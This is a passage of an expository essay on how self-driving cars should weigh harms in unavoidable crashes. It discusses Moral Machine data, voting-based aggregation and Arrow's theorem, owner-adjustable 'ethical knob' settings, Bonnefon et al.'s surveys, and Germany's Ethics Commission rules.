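A survey can't show what is right, and Awad and colleagues don't claim that theirs does. They write that policymakers shouldn't treat it as conclusive even about what the public wants. Their best argument for considering it is that the cars will prevent deaths only if people buy them and tolerate them on the roads, and people may refuse if the cars behave in ways they find monstrous. German ethics guidelines, for example, forbid cars to choose victims by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the players' strong preference for saving children. Awad and colleagues warn that officials who adopt such a rule will have to explain it and will face a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child, but they don't conclude that Germany should drop the rule.

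Fairness is another reason to ask the public. Pedestrians and cyclists will bear some of the risk from these cars without having chosen the software, so they have a claim to be heard before a company decides how its cars will weigh harms. That claim doesn't extend to the final say, so moral argument can still overrule a majority. Some computer scientists have nevertheless used the Moral Machine's data to build a system in which the public's judgments determine the manoeuvre.

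## A voting system that decides from people's judgments

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used answers from the Moral Machine to build a system that chooses how a car should manoeuvre in a crash by simulating a vote among the people who gave them. Ethicists haven't agreed on principles that a programmer could write down, so the researchers propose using society's combined opinion instead. They intend the system as a last resort, for when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it. The system has four steps.

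1. **Collect.** People compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 players, or about 14 each.
2. **Learn.** An algorithm uses each player's answers to estimate how that player would compare any two outcomes, including ones the player never saw.
3. **Summarise.** The system averages the 1.3 million individual models into one, long before any emergency.
4. **Vote.** In an emergency, the car lists its options, uses the averaged model to work out how voters would rank them, and applies a voting rule.

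In step 2, each outcome is a list of 23 numbers. Twenty of them count characters of different types, such as girls, elderly men, female doctors and dogs. The other three give the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. The algorithm finds a weight for each number, so that the weighted sums predict the player's choices. The model also adds a random error to each sum, which makes it a random-utility model. This version, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone and the statistician Frederick Mosteller, draws the errors from a bell curve. The result is

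P(player prefers x to z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

where x and z are the two lists of numbers, β is the player's list of weights, and Φ(d) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below d. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a player's weights give 0.8 to an outcome that spares a child and 0.3 to one that spares an adult. The player should then choose to spare the child with probability Φ(0.5), or 69% of the time. If both weights were twice as large, the figure would be 84%. Larger weights therefore mean more consistent answers.

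Fourteen answers are too few to estimate 23 weights well. In simulations with 20 features, the learned models picked the correct winner from five options 74.6% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 88.2% of the time with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues report that later researchers improved the predictions by assuming that all players' weights come from a common distribution, which let each model draw on everyone's answers. Another project, which allocates donated food in Pittsburgh, questioned a few dozen people who knew the work well. Many answered up to 100 questions, and their models predicted their choices about 90% of the time.

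### A vote on the blocked lane

The Moral Machine's scenarios didn't include risks or injuries, so the system as built can't represent the blocked lane. But step 4 works for any set of rankings. Suppose again that the three scorers' groups make up 35%, 45% and 20% of the public, and that everyone ranks the options by their own totals.

| Group | Share | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
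| Scorer 1 | 35% | A: brake | C: bus lane | B: swerve |
| Scorer 2 | 45% | B: swerve | A: brake | C: bus lane |
| Scorer 3 | 20% | C: bus lane | B: swerve | A: brake |

Braking beats the bus lane by 80% to 20%, the bus lane beats swerving by 55% to 45%, and swerving beats braking by 65% to 35%. Whatever the car does, a majority would have preferred another option. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's own ranking is consistent, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

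The Borda count avoids the circle by giving each option 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third:

A: 0.35 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = **1.15**

B: 0.35 × 0 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 1.10

C: 0.35 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.20 × 2 = 0.75

Braking wins narrowly, but most of the other well-known rules disagree.

| Rule | How it picks a winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Most points | Brake |
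| Plurality | Most first places | Swerve |
| Instant runoff | Drops the option with fewest first places, then recounts | Swerve |
| Ranked pairs | Ignores the narrowest majority in the circle | Swerve |
| Copeland | Most victories in two-way contests | Three-way tie |

Picking the winner that most voting rules agree on would not be reliable. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an election with 23 voters in which the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs each produce a different winner.

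The Borda result can also change when a losing option is removed. If a lorry were parked in the bus lane, the car could only brake or swerve. Swerving would then win by 65% to 35%, so the car would swerve instead of braking.

Adding an option can have the same effect. Conitzer and colleagues warn that the Borda count handles clones badly, where clones are options that voters regard as nearly the same. A planner generates many clones. Suppose the car could also swerve slightly later, and everyone ranks this just below the ordinary swerve. With four options, the ranks are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The ordinary swerve gets 2.10 points and braking gets 1.50, so the car swerves.

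Voters can also manipulate the count. Scorer 2's group wants the car to swerve. If members making up a tenth of the public falsely ranked braking last, braking would fall to 1.05 points and swerving would win. If the whole group did this, the bus lane, the option they like least, would win.

Conitzer and colleagues point out that taking the median of people's ratings discourages this kind of exaggeration, because making an extreme rating more extreme doesn't change the middle one. An engineer could also take the median of harm scores, but the car's decision would still depend on the choice of unit. If a death is set at 1, the median scores are Scorer 2's and the car swerves, but if a minor injury is set at 1, the median scores are Scorer 1's and the car brakes.

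### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can avoid all these difficulties. Any rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking must violate at least one of the five conditions in the table.

| Condition | What it requires | A way out that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for any set of individual rankings | Allow only sets of rankings that can't produce a circle |
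| Consistent ranking | The collective ranking compares every pair and never goes in a circle | Majority voting on each pair |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers x to y, so does the collective ranking | A fixed rule, such as always braking, whatever people think |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y | Borda count, instant runoff, ranked pairs |
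| No dictator | No single voter's preferences always prevail | My Favourite Theory, if the "voters" are moral views with fixed credences |

Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that a rule must give up independence to avoid dictators, ruling groups and vetoes. A car that follows such a rule may brake or swerve depending on whether the bus lane is free.

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, so another way around it is to count how strongly people hold their preferences. A strong preference in a minority can then outweigh a mild one in a majority. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, warns that this requires measuring strength and comparing it between people. Some people also hold values they refuse to trade off at all. One person might think that nobody may pollute beyond a certain level, and another that nobody may restrict how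 people drive. A system that measured these views accurately might end up with two conflicting preferences, both infinitely strong. Capping their strength would resolve the conflict but misrepresent both people's views.

### How averaging removes the circle

Noothigattu and colleagues' system also uses strength of preference, because it averages the players' weights before holding a vote. The averaged model gives each option one mean score, so the resulting ranking can't be circular. If braking scores higher than swerving, and swerving higher than the bus lane, then braking must score higher than the bus lane.

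The proof that this also settles the vote depends on swap-dominance. Option x swap-dominates option y if every ranking with x above y has at least as much support as the same ranking with x and y exchanged. This is a much stronger condition than winning a majority. In the blocked-lane example, 80% of people prefer braking to the bus lane, but braking doesn't swap-dominate it, because nobody holds the ranking "brake, swerve, bus lane" and 20% hold the exchanged ranking, "bus lane, swerve, brake". No option in the example swap-dominates any other, so the voting rules can pick different winners.

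In a Thurstone–Mosteller model, however, an option with a higher mean score always swap-dominates one with a lower score. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the option with the highest mean score then wins, or at least ties for first place, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all qualify. (*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, a 2022 paper, builds on this work by proposing further efficiency properties for voting rules.)

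The car therefore calculates one weighted sum for each option and picks the option with the highest sum, instead of holding a vote. This is fast enough for an emergency, whereas consulting 1.3 million models would not be. Removing a losing option also can't change the winner under the Borda count or Copeland's rule. The system gives up Arrow's unrestricted domain condition, because its voting rule only receives rankings that a single list of weights could produce. The public's real rankings may not fit any such list.

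The averaging in step 3 therefore decides the outcome. Suppose engineers added the expected numbers of deaths, serious injuries and minor injuries to the features, and all three scorers' groups had the same weight for a death. The averaged model would then rank the options by their average totals in deaths, and the car would swerve, even though a Borda count of the groups' actual rankings favours braking. If the weights of Scorer 3's group were all 1.5 times as large, the car would take the bus lane. A group can get larger weights just by answering more consistently, so people's consistency in effect determines the choice of unit. With so few answers, even that consistency is hard to measure, because many different sets of weights may predict every one of a player's choices, and doubling all the weights in such a set makes it fit even better.

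Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging on 3,000 sets of Moral Machine outcomes. They compared the averaged model's winner with the winner of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models. The winners matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Cases like the blocked lane therefore seem to be rare in this data, perhaps because most players lean the same way on the main questions. But the test doesn't show that the individual models describe the players correctly, and the researchers had no record of what the whole group would choose.

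Averaging also hides disagreement. If half the voters strongly favour passengers and half favour pedestrians just as strongly, the average weight is zero, the same as if nobody cared. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines this averaging method. A minority might object to it because they can get their way less often than their share of the population would suggest. Suppose 70% of people share one list of weights and 30% share another. Each list can be drawn as an arrow. Suppose also that the arrows are equally long and that disputes are equally likely to arise in every direction. If the arrows are at right angles, the minority gets its way in about 26% of the disputes between the groups. If they are nearly opposite, at 150 degrees, it does so in only about 13%.

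Keeping several averaged models, one for each cluster of similar voters, would preserve more of this information. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest this but note that their theory would no longer apply. If each of the three scorers had a separate model, the circle could return.

### Letting moral principles vote

Conitzer and colleagues mention that the voters ranking the options could be moral principles instead of people. Kuilman and colleagues had already tried this with the credences they derived from Moral Machine answers. They set up a "moral parliament" of 100 delegates and gave each of their six principles seats in proportion to its credence. Three principles were utilitarian: save the most lives including animals, save the most human lives, or save the most years of human life. Two required the car to sacrifice its passengers instead of pedestrians, and one of these also required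 it not to swerve if it couldn't do so. The last protected pedestrians who were crossing legally.

For each dilemma, the parliament decided by majority vote, by a form of Borda count, or by My Favourite Theory, which lets the largest bloc choose. Kuilman and colleagues then counted how many of the six principles each decision respected or violated. The Borda count seemed to work well on average, but they don't call it significantly better, partly because the parliament left out views, such as virtue ethics, that they couldn't turn into a formula.

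That caution is right, and the study also couldn't test how the Borda count handles circles or clones. Every Moral Machine dilemma has only two options, and with two options a Borda count is a majority vote, except that delegates here could give both options zero points when their principle favoured neither. The count of principles is also biased towards saving the most people, because the first two utilitarian principles agree whenever no animals are involved, so a decision that saves the most people then scores twice.

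### Training a car on two people's preferences

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training chatbots, instead of an explicit vote. People compare pairs of responses, a "reward model" learns to predict which they will prefer, and the system learns to choose responses that the reward model scores highly. Their ethical decision head is a small neural network that takes over when braking can't prevent a collision and chooses whether the car stays on course, swerves left or swerves right.

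The researchers wrote 200 collision scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. Two people from a college population, with no training in ethics, judged which of two responses was more ethical. The researchers then tested how often the network trained on these judgments followed a utilitarian rule, which they defined as choosing the manoeuvre with the fewest pedestrian casualties. It did so in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When they removed the human feedback and trained the network directly on a reward they had designed, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They also tested a "Kantian" rule, but that rule always required staying on course, so the test only confirmed that the training software worked.

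The evidence is too weak to support Mbrice and colleagues' conclusion that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over minimising casualties, and that the network learned this preference faithfully. A score of 42.5% is 17 out of 40, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 58%. The 90.3% can't be a score on the same test, since 36 correct answers would give 90% and 37 would give 92.5%. It is the peak of the training curve, and a peak overstates a system's accuracy when that accuracy fluctuates.

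The network's mistakes also don't fit the explanation well. The network trained on human feedback never swerved left, even though that was the correct answer in half of all scenarios. But it did swerve right, and raters who disliked swerving should have disliked it in both directions. A training fault seems at least as likely, and the preprint describes the reward model as overfitting to noise in the human preferences.

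Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their result concerns only these two raters. A larger panel would reduce the influence of individual quirks, but the reward model would still merge everyone's answers into a single score for each action. Conitzer and colleagues note that some standard versions of this method implicitly use a Borda count, whose outcome can change when near-identical options ("clones") are added. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys similar failures and argues that the choice of aggregation rule should be explicit.

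### Choosing the voters, the question and the rule

Baum argues that a company can't avoid moral decisions by holding a vote, because designers have to make three decisions before anyone votes. They must decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those people think (measurement), and how to combine the answers (aggregation). A vote can't settle these matters from the start, because someone must first decide who votes on them and how. Women in the United States, for example, first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

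His examples involve ordinary driving. A car that learns how fast to go from its occupants gives no standing to the people who breathe its exhaust. One study he cites found that a self-driving car's energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on its programming, which adds up across a large fleet. Even when only one person's values count, the car's behavior depends on how those values are measured. Suppose an environmentalist drives fast but thinks people should drive slowly. Her car could be said to follow her values whether it sped up after observing her driving or slowed down after asking her opinion.

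Noothigattu and colleagues had to make all three decisions to build their system. The voters were whoever chose to play the game. The researchers described the victims by features that included gender and profession, which they admit may be contentious, and combined the answers by averaging the weights. Baum and Slavkovik argue that voting "merely relocates" the moral judgment, often to a place where it is harder to see. In the blocked lane, a company would be choosing to brake if it adopted the Borda count and to swerve if it adopted instant runoff, but in either case it could say that the public had decided.

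Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could also deliberately change the public's values to bias systems that follow society's combined view.

Conitzer and colleagues nevertheless think that developers should use social choice theory. They argue that including more people is fairer, that a diverse group is less likely to overlook something important, and that people are more likely to accept a system they helped to shape. They agree that designers must decide whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers, but they see this as a reason to use the theory, because researchers in the field have studied these decisions for decades. Developers who collect feedback will combine it somehow, they argue, and may do so badly without noticing if they ignore this research.

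Baum's criticism doesn't refute the argument from fairness. A company has to choose some harm scores, and a published voting rule that outsiders can challenge is fairer to cyclists than a table its engineers wrote in private. The argument from accuracy is less convincing because, as Baum points out, calling a crowd's moral judgment "better" requires a standard that doesn't come from the crowd.

Baum and Slavkovik don't want to abandon voting either, but they want designers to state their assumptions, justify them and leave them open to revision. They also question whether every decision should go to a vote, citing Amartya Sen's "liberalism" condition, which reserves some matters for individuals. Someone who objects to nudity, for example, may want their phone to block nude pictures, whatever the majority thinks. Giving a car's owner the same control is harder to justify, because how the car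 is programmed also affects other people's safety.

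## Letting each owner choose the car's setting

A company that can't find a fair way to combine people's views could let each owner set the car's priorities instead. The philosopher Jason Millar argued for this in 2014 with a thought experiment called the tunnel problem. A self-driving car is taking one passenger along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. A child runs into the road and falls in front of the entrance. The car can go straight and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger.

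Millar thinks the passenger should decide how the car reacts. He treats this as an end-of-life decision, which medical ethics leaves to the patient. He considers it paternalistic for an engineer to fix the answer in advance, because that takes the decision away from the person whose life is at stake. As Nyholm summarizes this view, the car should be a "proxy" for its user's moral outlook. When the Open Roboethics Initiative put the case to readers of a robotics website, 64% of those who answered would have the car kill the child. Asked who should decide, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% the manufacturer.

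The comparison with medicine supports only part of Millar's conclusion. A patient who refuses treatment risks nobody else's life, but a passenger who tells the car to go straight on kills a child. Millar has a good argument against sacrificing passengers without their consent, but a weaker one for letting them sacrifice other people who haven't consented either.

### How the ethical knob works

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose a knob that runs from altruist through impartial to egoist. In altruist mode the car always sacrifices its passengers to save others, and in egoist mode it always sacrifices others to save its passengers. In impartial mode it minimises deaths and breaks ties by a default or a random choice. An owner could adjust the knob before each trip, for example when a child is on board.

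Three knob positions are enough if it is certain who will die. When deaths are uncertain, Contissa and colleagues use a continuous scale. The knob's position *x*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a passenger's life, and everyone else's life has the weight 1 − *x*. For each option, the car multiplies each person's weight by their probability of death and adds up the results. It then picks the option with the smallest total.

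Suppose the knob is at 0.6, so the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much as a stranger's. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. The totals are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, the total for going straight would be 0.28 and the car would go straight, although an impartial car would still swerve.

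The same formula works for injuries if expected harm replaces the probability of death. In the blocked lane, suppose again that a parked lorry closes the bus lane, so the car can only brake or swerve towards the two cyclists. It swerves when

0.040*x* > *T*(1 − *x*)

where *T* is the cyclists' total expected harm. By Scorer 1's scores *T* is 0.052, and the car swerves if *x* is above about 0.57. By Scorer 2's scores *T* is 0.030, and the car swerves if *x* is above about 0.43. An owner who sets the knob exactly in the middle therefore gets a car that brakes or swerves depending on whose harm scores the company installed. The knob lets owners disagree about how much their own safety counts, but it doesn't let them disagree about how bad a broken leg is. For that they would need a second control.

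### Who would be liable

Contissa and colleagues think that legal responsibility would fall largely on whoever chose the setting. Their argument depends on the defence of necessity, which many legal systems offer to someone who harms another person to escape a serious danger. The danger must be present and not of the person's own making, there must be no other way out, and the harm must be proportionate. A human driver who hits pedestrians because swerving would be fatal can invoke this defence, and Contissa and colleagues think this holds even if several pedestrians die. A programmer who chose the same outcome in advance was never in danger, so the defence is doubtful, and they think no legal system would excuse programming a car to kill many people to save one.

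With a knob, the person who chooses the setting is also the person in danger. The defence might then protect that person from criminal liability, although they could still owe compensation. Insurers would presumably charge more for selfish settings, and the manufacturer would be liable if it built a knob that allowed illegal ones. The knob would have no effect when the passenger is safe. For example, if the car had to hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, it would hit the one passer-by whatever the setting.

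A weakness in this argument is that the owner sets the knob in advance, when nobody is in danger. Contissa and colleagues accept that choosing in advance removes the usual excuse that the driver merely let the car stay on course. They think the necessity defense may still apply because the owner had this kind of danger in mind, but a court could reply that the danger was imagined rather than present when the owner chose the setting.

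Proportionality also limits how selfish a setting can be. If an owner valued their own life at 99 times a stranger's, their car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 2% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the defence would cover this, and leave the limit to regulators or courts.

### Cars people approve of and cars they would buy

Owners might choose generous settings, and then the limit would hardly matter. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan investigated this in six surveys, published in *Science* (2016) and reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*. Between June and November 2015, they paid 1,928 Americans 25 cents each to answer questions on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They discarded the answers of people who failed a simple attention check, typically about 10%.

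| Study | Participants | What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill 10 pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | The same question, with between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of the sacrifice to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, if a family member may be riding with you? | Median of 50 out of 100 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
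| 4 | 267 | Divide 100 points among different algorithms | A car that kills its passenger to save 10 people got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for the participant's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement was below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Would you buy a car if the government required it to minimise deaths? | Median of 21 with the requirement, 59 without |

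Participants thought the self-sacrificing car was the moral one and wanted other people to have it, but they were less willing to buy it themselves. In the third study, participants approved less of the sacrifice when they imagined a relative in the car, though average approval stayed above the midpoint. Participants opposed a legal requirement less strongly for cars than for human drivers, but even when the car could save ten people, agreement with enforcing the sacrifice averaged only about 40 out of 100.

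The survey recorded what people said they would do about a car nobody could buy, and its sample doesn't represent the American public. Participants were lukewarm even about the car that would protect them. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that opinion may change, and their scenarios described every death as certain. In a later German survey of ordinary traffic, people accepted some risk themselves to protect others, which led Krügel and Uhl to suggest that the conflict may be smaller when the car distributes risks. That survey didn't measure what people would buy, so it qualifies the 2016 result but doesn't overturn it.

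Bonnefon and colleagues also worry that legally requiring self-driving cars to be impartial could lead to more deaths. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the cars cause 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, and that the requirement raises this reduction to 81%. If the cars cover half of all miles without the requirement, they prevent 40% of road deaths. If the requirement puts off enough buyers to reduce that share to 45%, they prevent only about 36%. The requirement would increase deaths overall if it reduced the share below 49.4%. Nyholm observes that a shrewd utilitarian might therefore recommend cars that protect their owners, to get more people to use them.

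### The case for one mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that people have a selfish reason to want the same setting in every car. Hübner and White explain the reasoning in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018). Suppose each owner can choose between a car that always puts its occupants' safety first and one that minimises harm to everyone. Whatever other owners choose, the protective car is safer for its own occupants. Selfish people will choose it straight away. Others would accept some risk for the common good but don't want selfish drivers to exploit them, so they eventually switch too. Everyone then faces more danger than if every car minimised harm, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

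Pan (2022) presents the argument in *Autonomous cars* with an example of three people in two cars. Harm-minimising cars cause one death on average, and selfish cars cause 1.5. These figures would follow if harm-minimising cars always spared the car with two occupants, while chance decided which selfish car was spared. Each person's risk of death would then be a third if all cars minimised harm and a half if all were selfish.

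The blocked lane can have the same structure. Suppose people don't differ in how much time they spend in cars or on bicycles. Each emergency involves one passenger and two cyclists, so on average a person will be a cyclist in two emergencies for every one in which they are a passenger. The table shows one person's total expected harm over those three emergencies, using Scorer 1's scores.

| | Everyone else's car brakes | Everyone else's car swerves |
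|---|---|---|
| My car brakes | 0.040 | 0.092 |
| My car swerves | 0 | 0.052 |

Swerving reduces a person's own expected harm by 0.040 whatever other cars do. But everyone's expected harm is 0.052 if all cars swerve, compared with only 0.040 if they all brake. Selfish owners who agree with Scorer 1 should therefore want the government to require braking.

By Scorer 2's scores, the figure is still 0.040 if every car brakes but only 0.030 if every car swerves. Each person gains by choosing a self-protecting car and gains again if everyone else chooses one, so there is no dilemma. Scorer 3 agrees, because the two scorers differ only about minor injuries. With the population shares used earlier, 65% of the public would think that a law requiring braking made everyone less safe. A law that only required cars to minimise harm would have to specify whose scores to use, which is the decision the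 personal setting was supposed to avoid.

Still, none of the scorers can dismiss the argument entirely. If braking carried only a 0.5% risk of death, all three would prefer it to swerving, so they would all see a dilemma and have reason to support a common rule. They disagree about which emergencies need such a rule, and the hard cases are those that put the passenger in substantial danger.

### People who are mostly drivers or mostly cyclists

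Gogoll and Müller assume that people can't predict their position in a future accident, so each person should consider every position equally likely. Hübner and White compare this with Harsanyi's argument, in which an observer has an equal chance of being anyone. Harsanyi required the observer to think this way for the sake of fairness, whereas Gogoll and Müller present the equal odds as a fact about self-interested people. The odds are often unequal, because some people drive everywhere and others don't own a car.

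Suppose someone is a cyclist in these emergencies *k* times as often as they are a passenger. By Scorer 1's scores, their harm is 0.026*k* if all cars swerve and 0.040 if all brake, so they gain from the braking rule only if *k* is above about 1.5. A committed motorist's *k* is lower than that, so they do better when everyone is selfish. By Scorer 2's scores, the threshold is about 2.7, so a keen cyclist may want a braking rule even though it raises the average person's harm.

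Defenders of a common rule can reply that nearly everyone walks sometimes, and that a motorist may have children who cycle. These facts narrow the differences between people but don't remove them. A better reply adopts Harsanyi's version and says that a fair rule shouldn't depend on how much anyone drives. But that is a moral argument, so defenders can't use it to tell people who reject it that they would be better off under the rule. Nyholm would prefer to argue from moral values from the start, because after a crash people will want a principle that directly justifies what the car did.

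A common rule can also be fairer when the total number of deaths is the same either way. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, quotes a later example from Bonnefon and colleagues in which two companies sell self-driving cars. Where human drivers would have killed 100 people, each company's cars kill 20. The first company's cars kill ten passengers and ten pedestrians, and the second's kill two passengers and 18 pedestrians. Buyers would prefer the second company, and the market would not protect pedestrians because they are not the ones buying the cars.

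### Duties to passengers and to bystanders

A parent may feel bound to protect a child in the back seat, and a rule that counts everyone equally seems to forbid this. Parfit's reply to Taurek, that a person may favour himself but others may not favour him, doesn't settle whether parents may favour their children, because parents owe their children more than they owe strangers. But the prisoner's dilemma applies to parents too. If the table above described a child who sometimes rides in the car and sometimes cycles, every parent who agreed with Scorer 1 would choose a car that swerves, and every child would be in more danger than if all the cars braked. A parent can therefore feel a special duty to the child and still consistently vote for a law that stops everyone from acting on that duty. This argument is weaker when the child never cycles.

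Hübner and White instead object that minimising harm ignores whether someone was already in danger. They compare Gogoll and Müller's reasoning to John Harris's "survival lottery", in which a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors kill them for their organs. Each person killed saves two or more others, so the lottery improves everyone's chances of survival, but hardly anyone would accept it. Hübner and White want crash rules to distinguish people involved in an impending crash from those who are not. In the blocked lane, the cyclists were in no danger until the car swerved, which counts against swerving even if Scorer 2 is right about the total.

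Like Frick's lottery for a deadly medical experiment, the survival lottery suggests that better odds for everyone aren't enough to justify a policy. But the parallel with a crash is inexact, because the doctors need their victims' bodies, while the swerve would go better if the cyclists weren't there. Cyclists also share the road with cars already and accept some risk from them. So someone who finds the survival lottery monstrous could still accept a rule that sometimes moves danger from one road user to another.

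Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He thinks personal settings let owners use strangers merely as a means to their own survival, and a mandatory setting would suspend people's moral autonomy and frighten them, much as a survival lottery would. He wants cars to have no rule for choosing one life over another. But Hübner and White point out that a car will react somehow in an unavoidable crash, whether or not its engineers planned the reaction. If a car without a setting always braked, the passenger in the blocked lane would face the full 4% risk of death.

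### Limits and charges

Nyholm suggests a compromise in which the law sets limits and owners choose within them, perhaps by being more altruistic than the law requires. Limits would also address an objection from the philosopher Patrick Lin, who called adjustable settings a "terrible idea" because some people might choose theirs on racist grounds. The knob already excludes such settings, since it distinguishes only between passengers and everyone else. An altruistic setting doesn't harm strangers, but it can put someone other than the owner at risk, such as a friend who borrows the car and didn't choose the setting.

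Another possibility is to charge owners for selfish settings. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, in slides also called *The Ethical Knob*, describe a simulation of 1,000 cars whose settings change with experience. The settings quickly became egoistic when selfish choices cost little in insurance premiums or fines, and altruistic when they cost a lot. The results are preliminary and follow fairly directly from making one choice more expensive.

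A charge equal to the harm the car does to others would lead a selfish owner to the impartial choice. By Scorer 1's scores, swerving spares the owner 0.040 and would incur a charge of 0.052, so the owner would brake. By Scorer 2's scores, the charge would be 0.030, so the owner would pay it and swerve. But a rich owner might pay the higher charge too, because the charge is in money and the risk is to the owner's life. The insurer would also need a table of harm scores to calculate the charge. The effect of a legal limit on the knob depends on the table too, since a car set to the midpoint brakes with one table and swerves with another. Germany's rules against weighing victims against each other suggest that some governments may not permit the calculation.

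## Germany's rules against weighing victims against each other

In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the state kill innocent people to save others. A federal ethics commission drew on this judgment when it wrote rules for self-driving cars in 2017, and in 2021 parliament put some of those rules into the Road Traffic Act. The rules forbid some of the trade-offs that a harm-minimising planner would make. They don't specify how to compare one injury with another, so carmakers still have to supply their own harm scores.

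### The hijacked aircraft

Germany passed the Aviation Security Act of 2005 in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in January 2003, when an armed man in a hijacked plane circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. The Act allowed the defence minister to have an aircraft shot down if that was the only way to stop someone who was about to use it to kill people. Six people challenged the Act, arguing that it let the state deliberately kill the victims of a crime. The court heard their case because they flew often enough that the Act could affect them.

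Suppose a plane with 100 passengers is heading for a stadium, where it would kill 5,000 people. If the air force does nothing, 5,100 people die. If it shoots the plane down, only the 100 passengers die, and they lose only the few minutes they had left. A utilitarian would shoot, however the harms are scored. Most believers in limited aggregation would too, since a few minutes of life is a small loss compared with the decades each spectator would lose.

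The court held that the state may not do this. One reason was technical, since the constitution didn't allow the federal government to use military weapons in disaster relief. The other was human dignity, the constitution's highest value, which forbids the state to treat a person as a mere object. The passengers are already helpless against the hijackers. The court reasoned that if the state shot, it too would treat them as objects, because it would kill them "as a means to save others" and deny them the value that every human being has.

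The judges also rejected several arguments against this conclusion. They called the idea that people consent to being shot down when they board a plane "an entirely preposterous fiction". They thought it made no difference that the passengers were doomed anyway, because the constitution protects a life equally however little of it remains. An organisation of cabin crew had told them that decision-makers on the ground could almost never be sure in time what was happening on board. The state has a duty to protect the people in the stadium, but it may use only constitutional means.

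The ruling didn't settle how a private company may program a car, because it concerned a statute that authorised soldiers to kill. The court also left open whether criminal law would punish someone who ordered a plane shot down with innocent people aboard. It saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane that carried only the attackers, who could save themselves by giving up.

The court's reasoning is still awkward for a planner that adds up harm. The court condemned shooting down the plane even though the passengers' deaths would be a side effect by Frances Kamm's test for trolley cases, since shooting down an empty plane would also have saved the stadium. By the same test, a car swerving towards cyclists doesn't use them, because the swerve would work just as well if they weren't there, but an engineer can't rely on this to distinguish the two cases.

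### What the Ethics Commission decided

The transport minister appointed the fourteen members of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). Udo Di Fabio, a former Constitutional Court judge, chaired it, and the other members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. They agreed on twenty rules.

Under rule 2, the state may license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". Because the test compares total harm, it permits residual risks, including deaths that would not have happened with human drivers, if total harm falls. The commission didn't specify how to add deaths and injuries together, but a fleet that causes fewer of both, as Waymo's very probably does where it operates, would pass however the two are weighted.

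Rule 7 gives human life top priority when a dangerous situation is unavoidable. A car must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. The commission admitted that this ranking can fail, since hitting an object could endanger people by causing an oil spill from a tanker or cutting off a city's electricity. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most cases.

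Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another. The commission thought nobody could program these choices in an ethically unquestionable way. Under German law, a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may decide that the driver was not to blame. The commission didn't think a programmer could turn such after-the-fact judgments into general instructions.

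The most important rule for harm scores is rule 9, which has four parts:

- Cars may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Cars may not "offset" one victim against another, for example by sacrificing one person to save several.
- "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."
- People who are involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not.

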